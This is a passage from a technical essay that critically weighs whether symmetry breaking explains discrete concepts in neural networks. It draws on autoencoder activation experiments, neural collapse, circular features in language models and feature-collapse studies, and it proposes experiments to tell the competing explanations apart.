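| Leaky-ReLU variants with sign flips | signed permutations | beams mostly on the axes, some about 25 degrees away |
| Rotation-equivariant tanh and Leaky-ReLU | orthogonal maps | mostly smooth |

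The variants with sign flips are the most informative because they resemble Leaky-ReLU in shape but tanh in symmetry. Their beams looked more like those of tanh, which supports Bird's claim that the symmetry group predicts the pattern better than the function's other properties do.

Bird attributes the single pair of beams in ordinary Leaky-ReLU networks to the directions (1, 1, …, 1) and (−1, −1, …, −1), which lie in the only two regions of constant sign that permutations leave in place. The plots can't confirm this because, with 18 neurons, a beam exactly along (1, 1, …, 1) has only a third of its length in any one plane, so it would fail the threshold and not appear.

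Beams also formed in networks with elementwise tanh trained on handwritten digits, although Bird had to brighten the plots to make the beams visible. In the networks trained on photographs, the beams became sharper as the number of neurons rose from 18 to 32.

When Bird used three compressed layers instead of one, the rotation-equivariant networks also formed clusters, in directions unrelated to the axes. These clusters largely faded in later layers. Bird attributes them to the task but did not test this by making the data more or less clustered. Whatever their cause, they show that a network can form clusters even when its activation function favours no direction.

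### What the density plots can establish

Bird discusses two ways the plots can mislead. First, a representation close to one axis appears in all 17 planes that contain that axis, so the combined plot exaggerates chance unevenness there. Even random points from a round Gaussian cloud produced faint clusters. Second, raw pixel values are never negative, so all photographs point in broadly similar directions, and a randomly initialised layer tends to send them somewhere between the axes. Standardising each pixel largely removed this effect, and the beams remained but were more diffuse. Both distortions affect all the networks, so they don't explain why beams appeared with one kind of function and not the other.

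The counts are weaker evidence of alignment than a ratio of 100 to 1 suggests. A random direction in 18 dimensions passes the threshold for a given plane with probability (1 − 0.75²)⁸, or about 0.0013. With 153 planes and the 60,000 images that Bird reports, representations spread evenly over all directions would give about 12,000 points. The elementwise networks gave about 200,000, roughly 16 times as many, which is still strong evidence of alignment. But one image can supply 17 points, so those 200,000 might come from only a fifth of the images. The counts therefore don't establish Bird's conclusion that the great majority of representations lie along the beams.

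The evidence for smoothness is weaker. If only 2,000 points pass the threshold, the plot for an equivariant network shows at most about 3% of the images. A tight cluster in a random direction would have at most a 21% chance of appearing in any of the 153 planes. If such clusters were common, a few should still have appeared across so many networks, but they rarely did in the shallow ones. A measure that doesn't depend on the axes, such as the distribution of angles between pairs of representations, would be a much better test.

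The plots can also miss beams. A beam equally close to four or more axes has at most 71% of its length in any plane spanned by two axes, so it falls below the threshold for being plotted. In some deeper networks, elementwise tanh produced fewer visible points than the equivariant version, and Bird suggests that the beams had moved to such directions. That may be right, but an explanation that fits both an increase and a decrease in visible points is hard to refute without another measurement.

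### Reconstruction error

Beams could make reconstruction worse if they merge representations that should stay distinct. On photographs with standardised pixels, networks with rotation-equivariant tanh had a lower test error than those with elementwise tanh at every width and depth that Bird tried. The advantage of the rotation-equivariant networks was larger with Leaky-ReLU. Results with tanh on raw pixels were mixed, and in one network with 32 neurons per layer the elementwise version did best. Bird calls these findings preliminary.

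Something other than the beams may explain the difference. Rotation-equivariant tanh preserves the direction of every representation, whereas elementwise tanh distorts it, so the equivariant version may lose less information about the photograph. The scale of the outputs also differs. With 18 neurons, elementwise tanh can produce vectors up to 4.2 long, but the equivariant version never exceeds 1. Neither function was tuned for the task. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) cautions that an elementwise function that works well may not do so when its shape is copied into a rotation-equivariant one.

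### Do the beams have meanings?

The controlled comparison shows only where representations gather. To interpret the beams, Bird relies on the spotlight study, which examined how the ten CIFAR classes were distributed along individual special directions.

In one network, ships and aeroplanes lay towards one end of a direction, and frogs, horses and deer towards the other. Bird interprets this as a contrast between sky or water and woodland. A second direction separated trucks and cars from dogs and cats. Bird thinks a third may respond to eyes and, mistakenly, to car headlights. The network had no class labels during training.

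Bird chose these examples by hand and describes the interpretations as subjective. Many interpretations can fit ten class averages, and some other directions hardly distinguished the classes. Bird found no signal along random directions, but the method counts only representations inside a narrow cone, and few lie near a random direction. Projecting all the representations onto a random direction might separate ships from frogs just as well. The evidence is also observational, so a stronger test would change a representation along one special direction and check whether the reconstructed photograph gained or lost the supposed property.

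All of this evidence comes from autoencoders with at most 32 neurons in each compressed layer. Bird has not tested the effect in transformers and expects predictions for them to be the hardest to derive, because their many components have different symmetries. Training with the Adam optimizer would also add a separate bias toward the coordinate axes.

### Neural collapse without permutation symmetry

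In Bird's experiments, discrete structure appeared when the network had less symmetry. In an experiment on permutations, clusters were instead tighter when training had more symmetry.

In neural collapse, the representations of each class merge into a tight cluster in a classifier's last layers, and the class averages end up equally far from one another. With ten classes, after subtracting the overall average, any two class averages have a cosine of −1/9. Experiments on neural collapse can test whether symmetry affects how completely a network merges the members of a category, but they can't show that a network invents categories of its own, because people choose the classes in advance.

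Ziyin and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one with a method that removes symmetries from the loss. They then calculated the correlations between the last-layer representations of ten images from each class. Images of the same class had nearly identical representations in the ordinary network, while clear differences remained within each class in the network trained with symmetries removed.

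The method comes from Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*. It replaces the usual weight-decay penalty, γ‖w‖², with

γ‖w − w₀‖²,

where w₀ is a random vector that stays fixed during training, so the penalty pulls the weights towards w₀ instead of zero. Suppose two interchangeable neurons have one weight each, 1 and 3. Ordinary weight decay gives a penalty of 10γ whichever neuron has which weight. If w₀ is (0.2, −0.1), the penalty is 10.25γ in one order and 9.05γ in the other, so swapping the neurons changes the loss.

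Swapping the neurons still doesn't change the network's function, so the method leaves this redundancy in place. It explicitly breaks the symmetry of the training objective, which is enough to affect training. Ziyin and colleagues started some small networks with groups of identical neurons, which ordinary training could not separate. With the random offset, training reached about the same loss regardless of how many neurons started out identical.

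The ResNet comparison is harder to interpret because the offset does more than remove permutation symmetry. It also removes other symmetries, such as sign flips and rescalings, and changes what weight decay favours. A network pulled towards random weights may keep some differences within a class simply because random weights do not merge the images of a class. A useful control would pull every neuron in a layer towards the same non-zero weights, which would change the target of weight decay while leaving the neurons interchangeable.

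The difference between the two ResNets grew when the researchers made weight decay ten times stronger. The ordinary network's representations became more concentrated in a few directions than the modified network's. This result is equally consistent with an effect of permutation symmetry and an effect of the new target, since stronger weight decay pulls harder towards that target.

Ziyin and colleagues go further and argue that neural collapse happens only with permutation symmetry. They reason that collapsed representations fill about as many dimensions as there are classes, while networks without symmetries always fill all their dimensions. But at the original strength of weight decay, the representations in both ResNets varied mainly along about ten directions. Representations can vary slightly in all the remaining directions and still form very tight clusters, so filling all the dimensions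 does not rule out neural collapse in practice.

The same paper reports a related pattern in a five-layer network. Early layers had many distinct neurons and their representations filled many dimensions, while later layers had fewer of both. The researchers take this as strong evidence that symmetry may drive the formation of abstract representations. However, the number of distinct neurons and the number of dimensions match partly by construction, because neurons with identical weights have identical activations, so duplicates can't add a dimension.

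Tight clusters do not seem necessary for good classification. In the 2024 paper, Ziyin and colleagues found that small random offsets did not significantly change ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 over ten runs. An experiment with vision transformers in the same paper concerns the loss of dimensions under strong weight decay rather than the formation of clusters.

The claim that neural collapse requires permutation symmetry is also stronger than the caveats in the same position paper, where Ziyin and colleagues allow that collapse may have causes other than the combination of symmetry and regularisation they favour.

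## Whether symmetry breaking explains discrete concepts

Some physicists call symmetry breaking "concept formation". *Minimal model of permutation symmetry in unsupervised learning* (2019) describes earlier work in which a small network, given enough unlabelled data, passes from a "random-guess phase" to a "concept-formation phase" by spontaneous symmetry breaking. Symmetry breaking can explain discrete concepts in general only if four premises hold.

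1. The network starts in a symmetric state, or trains under symmetric rules.
2. Training or the architecture breaks the symmetry.
3. The possible outcomes are discrete.
4. Those outcomes are the concepts that the network uses.

If all four are true, symmetry breaking explains why the network has discrete concepts.

### Is there a symmetry to break?

For neurons, the first two premises are fairly safe. The neurons in a layer are usually interchangeable, and in the teacher-student models, small initial differences grew until each neuron had its own role. A random start is not exactly symmetric, but it favours no neuron in advance, which is enough for the argument.

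For directions, the first two premises conflict. Elementwise activation functions and Adam treat some directions differently from the first step, so a network that uses them never has the rotation symmetry it is supposed to lose. Defenders can reply that an explanation may compare two networks instead of two moments in one network's training. Bird's beams appeared with elementwise functions and mostly not with rotation-equivariant ones, so the missing symmetry made a difference. This is a good reply, but it makes the explanation about the network's design and no longer requires anything during training that resembles a magnet settling on a direction.

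Breaking a symmetry can also leave the network's function unchanged, as when weight decay breaks the rescaling symmetry of a pair of weights. Ersoy and colleagues show that weight decay makes the loss curve upwards along the rescaling direction, while the Fisher information along that direction stays at zero. Fisher information measures how well observations can distinguish nearby weight settings, so the network has learned nothing more about the task when this symmetry breaks.

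### Features that stay continuous

Some features of language models seem to vary smoothly, which is a problem for Premise 3. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one direction. They grouped similar atoms from sparse autoencoders and reconstructed representations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay in calendar order around a circle.

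To test whether models use these circles, the researchers asked them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then moved the day's representation to another point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the day's whole representation. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 and 10 questions correctly, so a model can have such a shape without being able to calculate with it.

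Anthropic researchers found a feature with many more values, the number of characters since the last line break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking this count. The researchers averaged the residual stream in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Replacing the average for one count with the average for another changed where the model predicted a line break, even when the researchers changed only those six dimensions.

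A sparse dictionary makes the same curve look discrete. Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary features for the character count. Each is active over a range that overlaps its neighbours' ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. Blending two or three neighbouring features reproduces the curve closely. They regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, much like the flat patches of Nelson and colleagues.

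### Shapes that come from a preserved symmetry

Symmetry does help to explain these curves, but the symmetry in question survives training. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often words occur near each other. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, they define

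M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j).

This number is positive when two words occur together more often than they would by chance. Simple models that give each word one fixed vector, such as word2vec, learn approximately the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. For months, M depends mainly on how far apart two months are, so it hardly changes if every month moves forward by one.

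The four seasons make a smaller example. Suppose the entries of M are 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. After we subtract the average vector, the remaining eigenvalues are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, which give the following representations.

| Season | First two coordinates | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | (0.63, 0) | 0.32 |
| Summer | (0, 0.63) | −0.32 |
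| Autumn | (−0.63, 0) | 0.32 |
| Winter | (0, −0.63) | −0.32 |

The first two coordinates place the seasons on a circle, because the shift symmetry forces two of the eigenvalues to be equal. The third places alternate seasons above and below the plane of the circle. Moving every season forward by one turns the circle by 90 degrees and reverses the sign of the third coordinate, which gives the same four points. The representation is therefore equivariant, and no season has a special place in it.

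With more words, the coordinates become waves of increasing frequency. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, the theory predicts an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in a large language model. When they deleted all the co-occurrences between months from a matrix of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August".

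Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other symmetry groups and measure how well the symmetries hold. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, the distance between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in M. In 371 Bach chorales, they measured how often the 24 major and minor chords occur near each other. Transposing all the chords, or turning them upside down so that major becomes minor, changed these statistics little, and a fully symmetric version of M accounted for 82% of the variation. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, in the order of the circle of fifths. After they rotated the prediction to fit, predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.98.

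Evidence from inside language models is weaker. For 188 stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2, the angle between two objects in the sky accounted for 49% of the variation in how similar their representations were. The theorems also apply to fixed word vectors, not to a transformer's activations, and Storan and colleagues expect many families of words to have no such symmetry. Still, these cases show that symmetry can shape a representation without breaking, and that the result can be a curve rather than separate pieces.

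### Seven days on a ring

A strong reply in defence of premise 3 is that a model may use a smooth-looking shape discretely. Engels and colleagues noticed that the representations of the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon. Their evidence for continuity was that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted the representation towards Sunday, while "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this interpretation in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B.

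They first moved the representation of a day steadily around the ring in layer 2. The model's predictions hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, as happens between the stable regions described earlier. They then looked for anything that might lie between the days on the ring.

- Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for events such as a train's departure by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.
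- Doubt between two days mostly moved the representation towards the centre of the ring, along the line for one of the days, and not around the ring from one day to the other.
- In ordinary web text, the days at first seemed widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from contexts that shifted all seven days together, and subtracting this common shift left seven clusters.

This is good evidence that the model treats weekdays as separate states, in the strict sense that its later computation responds to them in steps rather than gradually. Gupta and colleagues add that the steps partly reflect changes in the scores for the seven weekday words, and that low sensitivity to small changes may not reliably indicate a genuine state. They leave continuously varying concepts such as colour to future work.

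Even if the seven states are real, symmetry breaking may not have produced them. The calendar has seven days and English has seven words for them, so the number was fixed before training began. Spontaneous symmetry breaking would also leave a system in one of several equivalent states, whereas a language model has all seven available and enters one depending on the text. The discreteness supports premise 3, but the vocabulary explains it better than a broken symmetry does.

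### Where the meaning comes from

Premise 4 is that the outcomes of symmetry breaking are the network's concepts. A small example shows the difference between what selects an outcome and what gives it meaning. Suppose one ReLU neuron with weights w reconstructs each input x as w ReLU(w·x), where every cat photograph is at m = (0.6, 0.8) and every dog photograph is at −m. The neuron can respond to only one group because w·x has opposite signs for cats and dogs. If w = m, it reconstructs cats perfectly and has a squared error of 1 on dogs.

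| Inputs | Average error of the possible outcomes | What small random starting weights decide |
|---|---|---|
| Half cats, half dogs | 0.5 for a cat detector, 0.5 for a dog detector | which animal |
| 80% cats, 20% dogs | 0.2 for a cat detector, 0.8 for a dog detector | which animal |
| Points spread evenly around a circle of radius one | 0.75 for every direction | the direction |

With equal groups, replacing w by −w leaves the average error the same, so the neuron breaks a symmetry spontaneously when it becomes a cat detector or a dog detector. Unequal frequencies break that symmetry explicitly. Half of all random starts still lead to the worse outcome, because a neuron that is off for cats receives no gradient from them. The frequencies do affect timing, since a cat detector initially grows four times as fast as a dog detector.

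In both cases the starting weights select one end of an axis set by the data. If the two groups lay at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) instead, the neuron would end up at one of those points. If photographs of trucks and ships replaced the cats and dogs at the same two points, the calculation would be identical, but the neuron would detect trucks or ships. Symmetry breaking therefore cannot be what makes the neuron a cat detector.

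In the last row, the neuron still specialises, although the data contain no categories. Harsh, Tubiana and colleagues observed something similar in a simple network that learns a probability distribution (*'Place-cell' emergence and learning of invariant data with restricted Boltzmann machines*, 2019). Its data were random patterns of 1 and −1 on a ring of 100 sites, in which neighbouring sites tended to agree and no site was special. A network with one hidden unit concentrated its weights around one place on the ring instead of spreading them evenly. The starting weights influenced the location of this place, and small irregularities in the finite data may have too. The width of the place was proportional to the distance over which sites were correlated. Networks with several units covered the ring with overlapping places, which drifted around it if training continued for long enough.

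Here a symmetry breaks, and the possible outcomes form almost a continuum. Harsh and colleagues also show that chance largely determines which place a unit responds to, while the data determine how much of the ring that place covers.

Defenders can accept all this and claim only that symmetry breaking might explain why and when units specialise, while the data explain what they specialise in. Similarly, a theory of magnetism explains why a piece of iron has a magnetic direction, even if it cannot predict which one. The teacher-student models support this more modest claim. But it explains specialised neurons, and a network can represent a category without a specialised neuron, as the rotated linear network from the beginning did.

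### Concepts that form when a symmetry returns

A discrete concept sometimes forms when training restores a symmetry. In *Feature Collapse*, Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2024) built an artificial language of 1,200 words divided equally among three concepts (for illustration, vegetables, dairy and meat). Each of 1,000 classes was a fixed sequence of 15 concepts, and any word for a concept could fill its slot, so replacing "cheese" with "butter" never changed the correct class. The network gave each word a vector and applied a linear classifier to the vectors. It was trained on five sentences per class.

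When all the words were equally common, words for the same concept ended up with nearly identical vectors, and the three clusters formed an equilateral triangle. The network classified every test sentence correctly. The researchers then gave the words of each concept very unequal frequencies, like those of real words.

| Word frequencies | Normalisation | Vectors for words with the same role | Test accuracy |
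|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | none | nearly identical | 100% |
| Unequal | none | same direction, longer for common words | 45% |
| Unequal | LayerNorm | nearly identical | 100% |

Laurent and colleagues also prove that words with the same role receive the same representation, given enough data and a sufficiently symmetric task. When some words are more frequent than others, the result requires LayerNorm. With 500 sentences per class, the network without LayerNorm also reached 100% accuracy, but its vectors still differed in length.

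Swapping two dairy words is a symmetry of the task when the words are equally common. Their random starting vectors lack this symmetry, and training restores it by merging the vectors. Unequal frequencies break the symmetry explicitly, and without normalisation they make the concept less sharp, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the four-premise argument. In the version without LayerNorm, one can also rotate all the word vectors and undo the rotation in the classifier. This symmetry does break, but the break affects only which way the triangle points, not which words belong together.

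The merging also depends on the size of the starting weights. *When Representations Align* (2024) predicts that inputs with the same target merge if these weights are small. In one experiment, a five-layer network had to report either the horizontal or the vertical position of a blob, depending on the context. The irrelevant position disappeared from the representation when the starting weights were small but remained when they were large. The architecture, task and loss were the same in both cases, so their symmetries cannot explain the difference. A defender of the symmetry-breaking explanation could still point out that small starting weights are closer to zero, the most symmetric state.

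### Telling the explanations apart

Discreteness can also come from the labels. Classifiers usually train on one-hot labels, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes how training on class labels suppresses other information about an image, including details needed to divide it into parts or fill in missing areas. If labels cause the clusters, the same photographs should form two clusters when the labels are "animal" and "vehicle", and ten when there are ten labels.

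Sparsity penalties are harder to separate from symmetry breaking, because a common one, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, changes under rotation. It is 5 for the code (5, 0) but 7 for the code (3, 4), although both codes have the same length. One could therefore count sparsity as explicit symmetry breaking. But if every preference for some directions counts, symmetry breaking explains very little, because two preferences with the same symmetries can favour opposite outcomes, as the functions with four minima showed.

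The table gives a prediction for each explanation and an experiment that would test it.

| Source of discreteness | Prediction | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters in the data | gaps in the representation follow gaps in the data | add intermediate examples and keep the network's design the same |
| One-hot labels | one cluster per label | give the same inputs coarser, finer or continuous targets |
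| Sparsity penalty | the pieces change with the size of the dictionary or the penalty | freeze the network, vary the dictionary and examine the points between atoms |
| Same role in the task | inputs merge if swapping them never changes the answer | keep the inputs but change which ones are interchangeable |
| Symmetry breaking | the pieces follow the symmetry group of the architecture or optimiser | change that symmetry and keep the data, targets and penalties the same |

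Bird ran a version of the last experiment but did not vary how clustered the data were. Combining that experiment with the first would be more informative. One could train networks to output the sine and cosine of an object's angle from pictures in which the object either faces every direction equally often or faces only eight directions. With these targets, no labels would divide the circle into categories. Half of the networks would have elementwise activation functions and half rotation-equivariant ones. If clusters appeared only with the eight directions, whatever the activation function, the data would explain them. If clusters appeared with evenly spread directions, but only in the elementwise networks, symmetry breaking would explain them.

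That second result would be the best evidence yet for premise 3, but it would make premise 4 harder to defend, since the clusters would divide the angles at places where nothing in the data changes. The clusters could still be concepts if later layers used them, just as people use time zones, whose boundaries are largely conventional. Showing this would require moving a representation across a cluster boundary and finding that the output changes much more than it does after an equal move within a cluster.
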